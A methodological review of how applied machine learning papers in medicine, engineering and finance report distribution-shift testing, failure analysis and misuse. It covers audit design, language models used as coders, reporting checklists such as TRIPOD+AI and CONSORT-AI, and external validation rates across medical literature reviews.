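# How applied machine learning papers report distribution shift, failures and misuse

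## What counts as a safety practice and how audits measure it

An applied machine learning paper uses machine learning to solve a problem in another field. Machine learning software learns patterns from example data instead of following hand-written rules. In medicine, Li, Xu and Luo (2026) built a model for the task described in their title, *Machine learning–based prediction of excessive daytime sleepiness in patients with Parkinson's disease*. In engineering, many papers train models to predict which parts of a computer program contain defects, so that testers can check those parts first. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) examined these papers. In finance, a typical recent paper has a language model choose trades and reports how those trades would have performed on past prices. Zhang (2026) audited 91 papers on language models in trading in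 *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*.

Most machine learning publications come from outside computer science. In *From inference to prediction*, Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026) found 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that name a machine learning technique in the title or abstract. Computer science accounts for 28% of them, engineering for 23% and medicine for 15%. The total is a high estimate, because the list of 255 techniques includes ordinary linear and logistic regression, and some of the engineering papers develop methods rather than apply them.

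People who had no part in a paper may later rely on its tests. A hospital considering a diagnostic model wants to know how well it will work on its own patients, but the paper's results cover only the data used in its tests. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) distinguish evaluating whether a learning method is good from evaluating whether a given model will work in a given setting. A single accuracy figure, measured on data that resemble the training data, is a reasonable way to compare methods. It is much less useful to the hospital, partly because accuracy gives equal weight to a missed illness and a false alarm.

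### The three practices

Testing a model under distribution shift, analysing its failures, and considering its misuse are three practices that give later users some of the information an average score leaves out.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which authors built a model and the data it receives in use. Write X for the model's inputs (a patient's age, say, and blood tests) and Y for the outcome it predicts. P(X,Y) then describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs, and it factors in two ways:

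P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs, and P(X|Y) the reverse. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, use these pieces to define the usual kinds of shift:

- A shift in the inputs (covariate shift) changes P(X) and leaves P(Y|X) alone. A model that learned from younger patients now receives older ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives an engineering case, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then runs at night.
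- A shift in outcome rates (label shift) changes P(Y) and leaves P(X|Y) alone. A disease becomes more or less common but looks the same in the people who have it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasons, public health measures and changing clinical practice among the causes.
- A shift in the relation between inputs and outcome (concept shift) changes P(Y|X) while P(X) stays put. A revised treatment protocol can do this, since patients with the same measurements now fare differently.

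Butler and colleagues add a less familiar case, in which the disease rate holds steady but new imaging equipment changes how the disease appears in the data. They also think that mixtures are more common than pure cases in healthcare. Different kinds of shift need different repairs. In their fictional example, a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, works at the hospital that developed it but fails at another. Investigators see that the input distribution differs and reweight the data, which barely helps. The right repair is to calibrate the measurements, because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient.

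Label shift can make a model far less useful without changing its accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people take a test that flags 90% of those who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are not (its specificity).

| | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy people flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |
| Share of all results that are right | 90% | 90% |

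In general, with prevalence p (the share of people who are ill), the share of positive results that are right is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

A paper could accurately report 90% on every measure for a model tested on equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers. In a screening clinic where one visitor in twenty is ill, two of every three of the model's alarms would be false. Even this example favors the model, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the clinic. As Butler and colleagues point out, patients in general practice tend to be at an earlier stage of disease than those in hospital, and early disease is often harder to detect.

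Authors can look for such problems before anyone uses the model. Internal validation tests the model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. External validation tests it on independently collected data, for example from another hospital or plant. A held-out part of the original dataset does not count as external, however large it is. An out-of-time test uses data from a later period than the training data. Data leakage can make the score on any of these tests falsely high. It occurs when training gives the model information that it would not have in use. For example, if recordings of one patient are in both the training set and the test set, the model can recognise the person instead of the disease.

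Failure analysis looks beyond a model's average score to when it fails, for whom and how badly. Hutchinson and colleagues mention a vision model that fails to recognise a pedestrian. Missing a person on the pavement and missing one crossing the road each add one to an error count, so distinguishing them requires examining each error.

A misuse consideration is a statement of how someone could use the model, its data or its method to do harm, or of safeguards against this. For example, an insurer could, in principle, use a model that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings to screen callers without their knowledge. The model's authors could name that risk or restrict access to the model. Such a statement takes a paragraph and no new data, so a second hospital's refusal to share its records, which often excuses missing external validation, does not excuse leaving it out.

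### How an audit is made

In an audit, researchers answer the same questions about each paper in a defined set and count the answers. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) is a clear example because it documents its procedure so fully. It examines what machine learning application papers report about the people who labelled the training data. Labels are the answers a model learns from, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" attached to a scan, and a model cannot be much better than its labels.

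They first searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for journal articles and conference papers from 2013 to 2018 with "machine learning" and a word beginning "classif" or "supervi" in the title, abstract or keywords. The search returned 25,883 papers, which formed the population for the audit. The choice of search terms affects the results because it excluded papers that used "neural network" but not "machine learning" in those fields.

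From this population they drew 200 papers at random within three groups: 70 from the social sciences and humanities, 60 from the life and biomedical sciences, and 70 from the physical and environmental sciences. The social science group made up 35% of the sample but only 21% of the population, so an unweighted total gives it too much weight. This had little effect here because the groups reported at similar rates, but auditors would need to reweight the total if rates differed sharply between fields.

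The team then answered up to fifteen questions about each paper, using written definitions for the hard cases. For example, a label of high blood pressure counted as human if it came from a doctor's diagnosis, but not if the researchers had run a script that applied a threshold to blood pressure readings. Much of an audit's result depends on rules this detailed, so comparing two audits requires comparing their rules.

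An audit needs more than one reader, because a lone reader will tend to miss passages and so undercount what papers report. Students practised on 40 other papers, and then at least four people independently labelled each of the 200 papers in the audit. Before any discussion, everyone who answered a question gave the same answer only 48% of the time, averaged over the questions. Most disagreements arose because someone had missed a passage, and fewer because two people read the same passage differently. The team discussed every dispute and re-examined the disputed papers at least a month later.

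Many audits summarise agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most papers if the practice is rare, as it usually is here. Suppose two coders read 100 papers, each finds the practice in five, and only one paper is on both lists. They agree on 92 papers, but chance alone would give 90.5% agreement, so kappa is about 0.16. Geiger and colleagues advise against relying on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, for data as lopsided as theirs. Still, the low kappa in this example reflects a real problem, since the coders agreed on only one of the nine papers that either of them flagged. For a rare practice, it helps to check how often coders agreed on the papers that have it.

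The last choice in an audit is the denominator. Of the 200 papers, 141 presented an original classifier, 103 of those used labels that came from human judgement, and 45 involved new human labelling. Only six of the 45 reported that several people had labelled each item, and three of the six gave a figure for how well those people agreed. Those three are 50% of the papers to which the question of agreement strictly applied, 7% of those with new labelling, and 1.5% of the sample. Auditors could correctly report any of these percentages. The most telling results are for the 45 papers with new labelling, of which 19 (42%) gave no information about who did the labelling and 31 (69%) did not make clear whether more than one person had labelled each item.

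### Reported, done and done well

Geiger and colleagues wanted to know what authors did, but they had only the papers, so they counted what authors reported. Such counts can understate or overstate actual practice. Clinical trial protocols, for example, sometimes record safeguards that the published article omits, and an audit of the article then makes practice look worse than it was. Coders also have to decide whether to record a method that an article never mentions as "not done" or "no information". Pinto Neto and Pinho (2026) report in *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* that many of the disagreements between their two reviewers concerned this choice.

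How strongly an omission suggests that a practice was skipped depends on the practice. Researchers who test a model at a second hospital have every reason to report it, because the test makes the paper stronger, so if a paper doesn't mention external validation, it probably didn't happen. A failure analysis may have been done informally and left out because it found nothing striking.

Counting whether authors did something well is even harder. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined technical reports for 40 openly released language models, which are not applied papers but illustrate the problem. The reports contained 73 claims that some part of the design or training was new. An audit that checked only for a comparison with and without the new part would have counted one for 39 claims (53%). In 20 of these, other things changed at the same time, so nobody could tell whether the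 new part made the difference. Only 19 claims (26% of the total) came with a controlled comparison. Similarly, a test on forty patients from a clinic with the same scanner meets most definitions of external validation but provides little evidence that a model works in other settings.

### Sampling error and coding error

Pinto Neto and Pinho found that 20 of 264 Parkinson's disease studies, or 7.6%, had external validation. If the 264 were a random sample from a large literature, the 95% interval would be about 5% to 11% (by the Wilson method, which suits small shares), precise enough to conclude that the practice is uncommon. A sample of ten would be far too small to estimate the share well. If the true share were 7.6%, ten random papers would include no externally validated study 45% of the time, and the 95% interval for zero out of ten extends up to 28%.

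The interval accounts only for random sampling error. Pinto Neto and Pinho chose the most cited papers for each type of measurement rather than a random sample, so the figure may not apply to other papers. The count also depends on judgement, since a stricter reading of two borderline studies would lower it from 20 to 18, and on how much of each paper is read. Wording in titles, abstracts and keywords identified only five of the 20, so an audit of abstracts would have missed most of them.

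Coding errors do the most damage when a practice is rare, for the same reason that false alarms swamp a screening test. Imagine a coder who spots a practice in 90% of the papers that have it and correctly rules it out in 90% of the papers that lack it. If 5% of papers have the practice, this coder will report 14%, nearly three times the truth, and two thirds of the papers on the "present" list will not belong there. An auditor who knows the coder's error rates can work backwards:

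true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 5%. To know the error rates, however, auditors have to check a sample of both the "absent" and the "present" papers.

### Language models as coders

Reading hundreds of full papers takes months, so several recent audits have used language models to read them. The most common safeguard is a quote check. Zhang required the models to support every non-empty code with a verbatim quote, and a script searched for the quote in the paper's text. Türkoğlu used the same kind of check and reduced a code to the lowest level if the script could not find its quote.

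A quote check catches invented evidence but not a real sentence that the model misread. For example, the model could quote "external validation remains a task for future work" accurately and still use it to support the wrong code. In Zhang's design, the check also doesn't test the answer "absent", which needs no quote, so it can't detect a passage that the model overlooked. Türkoğlu's rule biases the count downward, since a quote that the script fails to match, perhaps because of badly extracted text, lowers the count.

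A second coder can find some of what the quote check misses. Zhang had a blind second coder repeat 18 papers, and agreement ranged from 89% to 100% depending on the question. On 18 papers, 89% means two disagreements, so the check could reveal little beyond a gross problem. Türkoğlu used two models from different companies on every report and a third to settle disputes, which decided 33 of the 73 claims.

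Two models are also less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared large numbers of models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same answer, and that more accurate models do this more. If two capable models both mistake a random split of one hospital's records for external validation, their agreement will seem to confirm the error.

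Combining different models still helps. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) had seven models and two reviewers with doctoral-level training judge ten papers on organoids (small lab-grown tissues) against 23 reporting criteria. Where the reviewers agreed with each other, five runs of a single model matched them 89.2% of the time, and a vote among five different models matched them 93.3% of the time. When a model's five runs all agreed, the answer matched the reviewers' in 93% of cases, compared with 55% when the runs split three to two, so an auditor can send the split cases to a person.

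People are an imperfect standard because they also disagree with each other. Romanov and colleagues' reviewers agreed with each other on 79.1% of judgements, and the models agreed with the reviewers on 81.1%. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), an audit of software engineering research, two people who sorted papers into 22 problem types agreed on 65.9%, and a model agreed with them on between 67.0% and 81.8%. On tasks like these, a good model seems to agree with a person about as often as another person does. This supports using models, but the level of disagreement is also a reason to distrust small differences in any audit, whether people or models did the coding.

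The most informative check compares a model's coding with that of people on a random set of papers. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) did this with 500 medical articles, and its model retrieved links to computer code with 92.3% accuracy. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), on research into text-generating systems, used 110 papers and found that the models' errors were almost all false positives, which inflate the count of a rare practice. Results also depend on what the model reads. Pinto Neto and Pinho gave a small model excerpts of at most 8,000 characters and had it make a preliminary judgement of each study's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design was to distort the result. Human reviewers kept the overall rating in only 45% of studies.

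### What existing audits cover

No published audit appears to count all three practices across medicine, engineering and finance. Hutchinson and colleagues come closest. They examined 195 papers with model evaluations from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 175 tested on data from the same distribution as the training data and 53 tested on other data; some did both. Among the 25 papers from a medical imaging conference, four used other data. Hutchinson and colleagues also observed that papers typically contained no error analysis, but they gave no count. They did not count misuse considerations, and most of the papers they examined aimed to improve methods rather than to solve a hospital's or a manufacturer's problem. Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) cover more fields in *Are We Learning Yet?*, but they sorted the criticisms in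 107 survey papers into types and did not measure how common each failure is.

The evidence on applied papers therefore comes from separate audits, each with its own set of papers and rules. For example, one measure is the share of Parkinson's studies with an independent patient group, and another is the share of trading papers with a test after the model's training ended. Both bear on distribution shift, but they measure different things, so using them to rank medicine against finance would mean very little.

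## What reporting checklists ask for and whether they change papers

A reporting checklist is an agreed list of what a given kind of paper should state. Authors can follow one when they plan or write up a study, reviewers can check a manuscript against it, and auditors can take their questions from it. Health research has the most checklists, with more than 500 in the EQUATOR Network's catalogue of reporting guidelines. A few of the newer ones cover machine learning. Their value to a hospital or a bank depends on which tests they cover and whether they lead authors to report more or test more.

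### What the checklists cover

TRIPOD+AI is for healthcare papers that build or test a prediction model, with machine learning or older regression methods. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) chose the 27 items (52 counting sub-items) in *TRIPOD+AI statement* through literature reviews, two survey rounds with 170 and then 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting. Several items concern distribution shift. Authors should say how representative their data are (item 5a) and identify any differences between the development and evaluation data in setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors (item 16). When they evaluate a model, they should also compare the distributions of important variables in the two datasets (item 20c). That comparison can reveal a shift in the inputs or in outcome rates, but it can easily miss a shift in the relation between inputs and outcome.

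TRIPOD+AI is less direct about failures. Authors should report performance for key subgroups (item 23a) and any variation in performance between hospitals or countries, if they examined it (items 12d and 23b). They should also describe how users should handle poor or missing input data (item 27a). No item asks authors to examine individual errors.

No item in TRIPOD+AI requires a test at a second hospital. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model. Authors who tested their model on a random fifth of one hospital's records can satisfy the checklist by clearly reporting this.

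CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients or clinicians get the AI system. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT 2010, the standard checklist for trials. Item 19 is the plainest request for failure analysis in any of these lists. Where it applies, authors should report the "results of any analysis of performance errors" and explain how they found the errors. If they neither planned nor did such an analysis, they should say why. Liu and colleagues define a performance error as any instance of the system not performing as expected, from a small drop in accuracy to producing no output, and leave investigators to specify what counts. One trial could therefore meet item 19 with a breakdown of missed tumours by size and another with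 a count of software crashes.

Other CONSORT-AI items cover some of the facts a later user needs to judge whether conditions have changed: which input data the trial accepted (item 4a ii), how staff fitted the system into the trial site (item 4b), which version of the algorithm they used (item 5 i) and how they handled poor-quality inputs (item 5 iii).

Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023, *reforms*) wrote the 32-question REFORMS checklist for what they call machine learning-based science in any field, meaning research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Authors who complete the checklist name the population their claim is about (item 1a) and justify why their data represent it (3g). They also give evidence of external validity (8a) and name contexts where they do not expect the findings to hold (8b). Three items cover data leakage, including one (6b) on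 dependencies between the training and test sets, such as recordings of the same patient appearing in both.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers language models in medicine. Papers should give the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the development and evaluation data (item 5c), which helps readers judge whether the model could have seen the test material in training. They should also report the presence and type of errors (item 7a), but only for tasks such as summarising, translating or answering questions at length, so item 7a does not apply to a study in which a language model forecasts deaths in intensive care.

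| Checklist | Distribution shift | Failures | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Differences between development and evaluation data (16, 20c); variation between sites (12d, 23b) | Performance in subgroups (23a); poor or missing inputs (27a) | No item |
| CONSORT-AI | Criteria for input data (4a ii); fit with the trial site (4b) | Analysis of performance errors, or a reason for having none (19) | No item |
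| REFORMS | Whether data represent the population (3g); external validity (8a) | Contexts where findings may not hold (8b) | No item |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Dates of text (5c); development against evaluation data, for studies with clinical outcomes (16c) | Presence and type of errors, for some tasks (7a) | No item |

None of the four checklists has an item on misuse. The closest items cover access. Under TRIPOD+AI and CONSORT-AI, authors state any restrictions on who may obtain or reuse the model, but they need not say what harm the restrictions are meant to prevent. A paper on a model that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings could satisfy every item without mentioning that an insurer might use the model on callers. Some machine learning conferences ask about safeguards on their submission forms, but few medical or engineering papers are submitted to those conferences.

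Coverage by sector is just as uneven. Medicine has separate lists for prediction models, trials, trial protocols, imaging studies and early clinical evaluation, and *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) added one for diagnostic tests. Outside medicine, according to Kapoor and colleagues, fields that adopt machine learning often have no fixed reporting standards, and this seems to be true of engineering and finance. Researchers have proposed minimum reporting standards for trading papers, but these are proposals rather than rules that journals enforce. REFORMS could fill part of the gap. It would apply to a paper claiming that a model can predict loan defaults in general, but Kapoor and colleagues exclude models that a company builds only for its own decisions.

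### Full reporting and sound testing

A fully reported study can still be a bad one, so reviewers use a different kind of tool to judge the study itself. For prediction models in healthcare, the current tool is *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). It has 34 questions, 16 on how well authors developed the model and 18 on the risk of bias in their evaluation of it. One of the 18 is whether there was evidence that authors who split their data avoided leakage.

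Authors who state that they tuned their model on the test patients have reported the step as TRIPOD+AI requires, but a reviewer using PROBAST+AI should mark the evaluation down because the score is probably too high. If they say nothing about tuning, the reviewer can't judge. Such omissions are common enough to affect how reviewers work. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026), a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older PROBAST because many of the studies it covered lacked details such as safeguards against leakage, so PROBAST+AI ratings would mostly have reflected underreporting rather than demonstrated bias.

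A model whose study is rated at low risk of bias may still perform poorly elsewhere. The PROBAST+AI questions rule out testing a model only on its training data, but they accept internal validation, which, if done well, can give a fair estimate for patients like those in the study. For other patients, Moons and colleagues provide a separate applicability rating, in which assessors compare the study's participants, predictors and outcome with their own intended use. A hospital has to make this comparison itself, and it needs the details on setting and participants that TRIPOD+AI asks papers to report. PROBAST+AI has no question on misuse.

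### What 65 trials reported

In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) provide the most detailed evidence on how far authors follow one of these checklists, CONSORT-AI. In September 2022 they searched three medical databases and the trial registries for trials published after the checklist appeared two years earlier, excluding any submitted to a journal before then. They found 65, including 24 from China and 12 from the United States. The most common kind of system, tested in 13 trials, marks suspicious tissue on the screen during an endoscopy. The median trial had 186 participants, and 39 of the 65 took place at a single centre, so most could not show whether results varied between sites.

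Two reviewers independently compared each trial with the 14 AI items, and two assessed the 37 older CONSORT items. The median trial met 90% of the 51 items, and the middle half of trials met between 77% and 94%. Two trials met every item. The median for the AI items alone was 86%, or 12 of 14.

Few authors seem to have worked from the checklist. Ten trials cited CONSORT-AI, nine cited only CONSORT 2010, five cited another extension for digital health, and 41 cited no reporting guideline. Few of their journals asked them to use CONSORT-AI. The trials appeared in 52 journals, and by May 2023 two of these required CONSORT-AI (*The Lancet Digital Health* and *The Lancet Gastroenterology*) and one recommended it (*Ophthalmology Science*), while 28 required CONSORT 2010 and another seven recommended it. The CONSORT-AI group had written to the editors of more than 110 journals.

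A median of 90% sounds as if little were missing, but it is an average over items of very different difficulty. On a list of 51 items, a trial at 90% omits about five. If every trial omitted a different five, each item would still appear in about nine trials out of ten. If they tended to omit the same five, those five would be almost absent from the literature while the median stayed at 90%. The trials were closer to the second pattern:

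| CONSORT-AI item | Trials meeting it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, in title or abstract | 100% |
| What the system outputs | 100% |
| How the output affected clinical decisions | 100% |
| Analysis of performance errors | 77% |
| Criteria for input data | 74% |
| Handling of poor-quality input data | 63% |
| Whether and how others can access the system or code | 42% |
| Version of the algorithm | 20% |

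Nine of the 14 AI items had reporting rates of 89% or higher. Most of these cover what the system is and how staff used it, which are hard to leave out of a trial report. One item requires a mention of AI in the title or abstract, and trials met it almost automatically because the search used such terms to find them. The items reported less often are those that later users need. For example, if a trial report doesn't name the system's version, a hospital can't tell whether the product on sale today is the one tested. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025), a review of 23 studies of kidney care, found a similar pattern with TRIPOD-LLM. Most studies adequately described their background and aims, but few addressed fairness, bias or the practical setting in which people would use the model.

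The 77% for error analysis is probably too high as well. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial, and item 19 also allows authors to justify having no analysis. At 77%, about 50 of the 65 trials met the item. If it did not apply to 20 of those 50, then 30 of the remaining 45 trials met it, or 67%, and some of those 30 might have given a reason instead of an analysis. Martindale and colleagues describe relatively few trials as reporting error analysis and call the practice non-standard. They also found the item hard to apply to some systems. In a trial of a therapy chatbot, for example, it is unclear what would count as an error, other than an obviously nonsensical reply.

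### Whether checklists cause the improvement

Trials that cited CONSORT-AI met a median of 96% of its items, against 84% for those that cited no guideline. The checklist may not have caused the 12-point difference, because careful authors are more likely both to look up a checklist and to report well without one.

Another comparison in the same study suggests that this matters. CONSORT 2010 has no items on AI, so requiring it should not improve the reporting of details such as algorithm versions. Yet trials in journals that required it met a median of 86% of the AI items, against 79% in journals that required no guideline, a difference of only one item in 14. The difference is probably due to stricter editors or better-prepared authors at these journals, and Martindale and colleagues also suggest closer editorial scrutiny. The same explanation could account for part of the 12 points. Trials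 in journals that required CONSORT-AI itself met 100% of items, but there were only two.

Comparisons over time avoid some of this problem, because they follow the same journal or conference. Kapoor and colleagues recount that about half of the 2018 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing both but didn't require it, and the proportion that did so rose to over 75%. An appendix to *REFORMS* describes an older case from education research. Reviewers could detect missing data in 16% of studies from 1999 and, after a task force of the American Psychological Association had recommended better reporting, in 42% of those from 2003. Studies are unlikely to have lost that much more data in four years, so the rise suggests that researchers had become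 more open about missing data.

The recommendation may not be the only cause of either rise. Code sharing was already becoming more common, so some of the increase at NeurIPS would probably have happened without a checklist. The conference also introduced a code submission policy and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce papers at around the same time. The mix of authors differs from year to year. Organisers also tend to introduce a checklist when concern about a problem is high, and that concern can itself change what authors do.

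A comparison group helps to separate these causes. If a similar venue introduced no checklist, then

estimated effect = (rise where there was a checklist) − (rise where there was none)

If code sharing at such a venue had risen by 15 points in the same year, the estimated effect of the NeurIPS programme would be about 10 points, not 25. Even that estimate assumes that, without the programme, code sharing would have changed by the same amount at both venues.

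Random assignment removes the need for that assumption. In 2015, researchers randomly assigned manuscripts on animal experiments submitted to *PLOS ONE* either to the journal's usual process or to a request that authors complete a reporting checklist called ARRIVE. No accepted manuscript in either group complied with the whole checklist, and reporting clearly improved on only one part of it, the conditions in which the animals lived. Complying with every item is a severe standard, and animal research differs from machine learning, but the result still gives reason to doubt that asking for a completed checklist improves reporting much by itself.

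The evidence is also mostly about what authors write down or share, which is the wrong outcome for a hospital or a bank. A checklist can plausibly get authors to name the version of their algorithm, which takes one line. Getting them to find a second hospital and test the model there is much harder, and neither the comparisons over time nor the trial of ARRIVE measured anything like it.

### What peer reviewers let through

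Reviewers could in principle enforce good testing without a checklist. In *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) examined how well this works in one small field, recognising emotions from electrical activity in the brain. They selected 101 journal papers from 2017 to 2023 that used the public dataset DEAP, favouring the most cited. DEAP holds recordings of 32 people who each watched 40 music videos and rated how they felt.

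Two readers checked each paper for four errors, all forms of data leakage. In 58 papers, the authors appeared to have cut each one-minute recording into short segments and put segments from the same recording in both the training and test sets. In 33, they seemed to have tuned the model's settings on all the data, and in 27, they seemed to have chosen its input variables that way. In 31, they had picked the best model or inputs by looking at test results. Altogether, 88 papers (87%) had at least one error, and 46 had two or more.

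The first error is especially damaging. Khan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell high from low ratings of how pleasant a video felt. When they kept all the segments of a recording together, it was about 52% accurate, barely better than chance. When they mixed the segments, accuracy passed 90% with six segments per recording and approached 100% with sixty. The classifier could do this without learning anything about emotion, because segments of one recording resemble each other. To show this, they put the electrodes on a watermelon, gave its recordings random labels, and saw a similar rise. Tuning on the test data also raised accuracy on the watermelon, from 50.5% to 77.6%.

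Khan and colleagues found these errors mainly by reading the published text, since only eight papers linked to code, and they conclude that reviewers should have been able to find them too. That seems fair, although some of their classifications rest on inference from vague wording. But the sample has no rejected manuscripts, so the 87% doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors. The figure would be 87% if 87% of submissions were flawed and reviewers caught none, or if 93% were flawed and reviewers rejected half of those and accepted every sound paper. In either case, a reader of this literature would be wrong to treat publication as evidence of a sound test.

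Their results have the same problem with items that do not apply. For the choice of input variables, 66 of the 101 papers counted as valid, but 64 of those had not reduced their input variables at all. Of the 37 papers that had, only two clearly did it correctly.

REFORMS has questions on these errors. A reviewer using items 6a and 6b would have had to look for a statement that authors prepared the data using only the training set and kept related samples together. Reviewers may not have time for this, since the number of papers keeps growing. In October 2026 arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 that September. *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) notes that checking a paper against a checklist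 by hand is slow, and tests whether language models can do some of the work for CONSORT-AI.

### Box-ticking

The usual objection to checklists is that authors add a sentence for each item and the journal records that the paper complies, but the research doesn't change. Evidence on data sharing strongly supports this objection. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data on request. For 1,669 of them (93%), the authors never provided the data, though all 1,792 would have passed an audit that only counted data sharing statements.

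Kapoor and colleagues answer a related complaint, that another checklist is a burden, by arguing that the same errors keep recurring across fields and are likely to get worse without a systematic response. They also designed REFORMS partly to discourage box-ticking. Authors must give a justification for many items, and for each item they give the page or section where a referee can find the relevant text. They can also use the questions while planning the study, when they can still split the data properly or look for a second source.

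Asking for a written justification works well, at least for leakage. Inventing a reason why the data represent the target population is harder than ticking "yes", and readers can at least see when the reason is weak. Even a bare admission is useful, because a hospital that reads "we did not test the model outside our own centre" knows it still has to do that testing. But written answers only help if someone reads the justifications critically and checks that any promises were kept.

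Some journals check before publication that a paper's code and data produce its reported results, as the strictest level of a widely used set of openness standards requires. This can take a long time. Two editors of a special issue of the sociology journal *Socius* spent 13 months trying to do it for 12 papers that all used the same dataset, and succeeded with seven.

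## Medical papers: how often models are tested on new patients

None of the main checklists requires a test at a second hospital, so authors decide whether to run one. Reviews of single diseases give the best evidence on how many run one, because the reviewers read the papers in full and record which data each test used. Six reviews from 2026 have usable counts.

Pinto Neto and Pinho's Parkinson's disease review covered 264 studies, which used voice recordings, brain scans, handwriting and other measurements. Of these, 20 had external validation, 218 used only internal validation, and 26 did not describe their testing clearly enough to tell. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) covered 213 studies, most of which classify a tumour or trace its outline on a scan.

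Two of the reviews are about kidney patients. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (Suleiman, Garba and colleagues, 2026) covered 169 studies. *From assistant to collaborator* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covered 100 studies of end-stage renal disease, in which patients need dialysis or a transplant. Eighty-three of those 100 studies used models that learn from data.

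*Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 studies of wearable sensors and similar devices, 44 of which proposed a classification model. *Machine learning-based assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer histopathology* (Dunenova, Sarsembayev and colleagues, 2026) examines 51 studies, grouped by task, of immune cells that enter breast tumours and help doctors judge how a patient will fare.

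| Subject | Studies counted | What counted as external | Externally tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease (Pinto Neto and Pinho) | 264, mostly the most cited for each type of measurement | A different cohort, site or dataset | 20 (8%) |
| Brain tumours on MRI (Brak and colleagues) | 213 | An independent dataset, including another public benchmark | 40 (19%) |
| Chronic kidney disease (Suleiman and colleagues) | 169, all from the Scopus database | Another region or institution (17 studies), or an independent cohort or dataset (4) | 21 (12%) |
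| End-stage renal disease (Wang and colleagues) | 83 | Independently collected data, including public benchmarks and data from a separate period | 22 (27%) |
| Mental health monitoring (Caragață and colleagues) | 44 | Independent data from a different site or period | 3 (7%) |
| Immune cells in breast cancer (Dunenova and colleagues): finding or classifying cells | 19 | External validation, coded separately from proof that training and test data did not overlap | 6 (32%) |
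| The same: predicting survival or recurrence | 18 | As above | 11 (61%) |
| The same: predicting response to treatment | 14 | As above | 8 (57%) |

Outside the breast cancer review, roughly three quarters or more of the studies in every row lack a test on outside data.

### What counts as external

The brain tumour figure depends heavily on what counts as an external test. Brak and colleagues included both tests on another public benchmark and tests on patients from independent hospitals. Multi-hospital clinical testing was rare, and most of the 40 studies had only the benchmark kind. For example, researchers might train a model on the 2020 edition of BraTS, a public competition dataset of brain tumour scans, and test it on the 2021 edition. Later editions reuse some scans from earlier ones, so unless the researchers remove the repeats, the test may include patients from the training data.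 The organisers also align every scan and remove the skull from the image before release, so a model that does well on both editions has still not been tested on raw hospital scans.

If more than half of the 40 studies tested only on benchmarks, at most 19 of the 213 (9%) tested on patients from independent hospitals. That is close to the Parkinson's figure, which at first looked much lower. The external tests in the Parkinson's review also varied in strength. Twelve of the 20 studies used an independent, separately collected cohort or dataset. Six trained on several groups or datasets and tested on the one left out, one tested on another site in the same research consortium, and one transferred a model between disorders. Several external test sets were small and came from a single institution.

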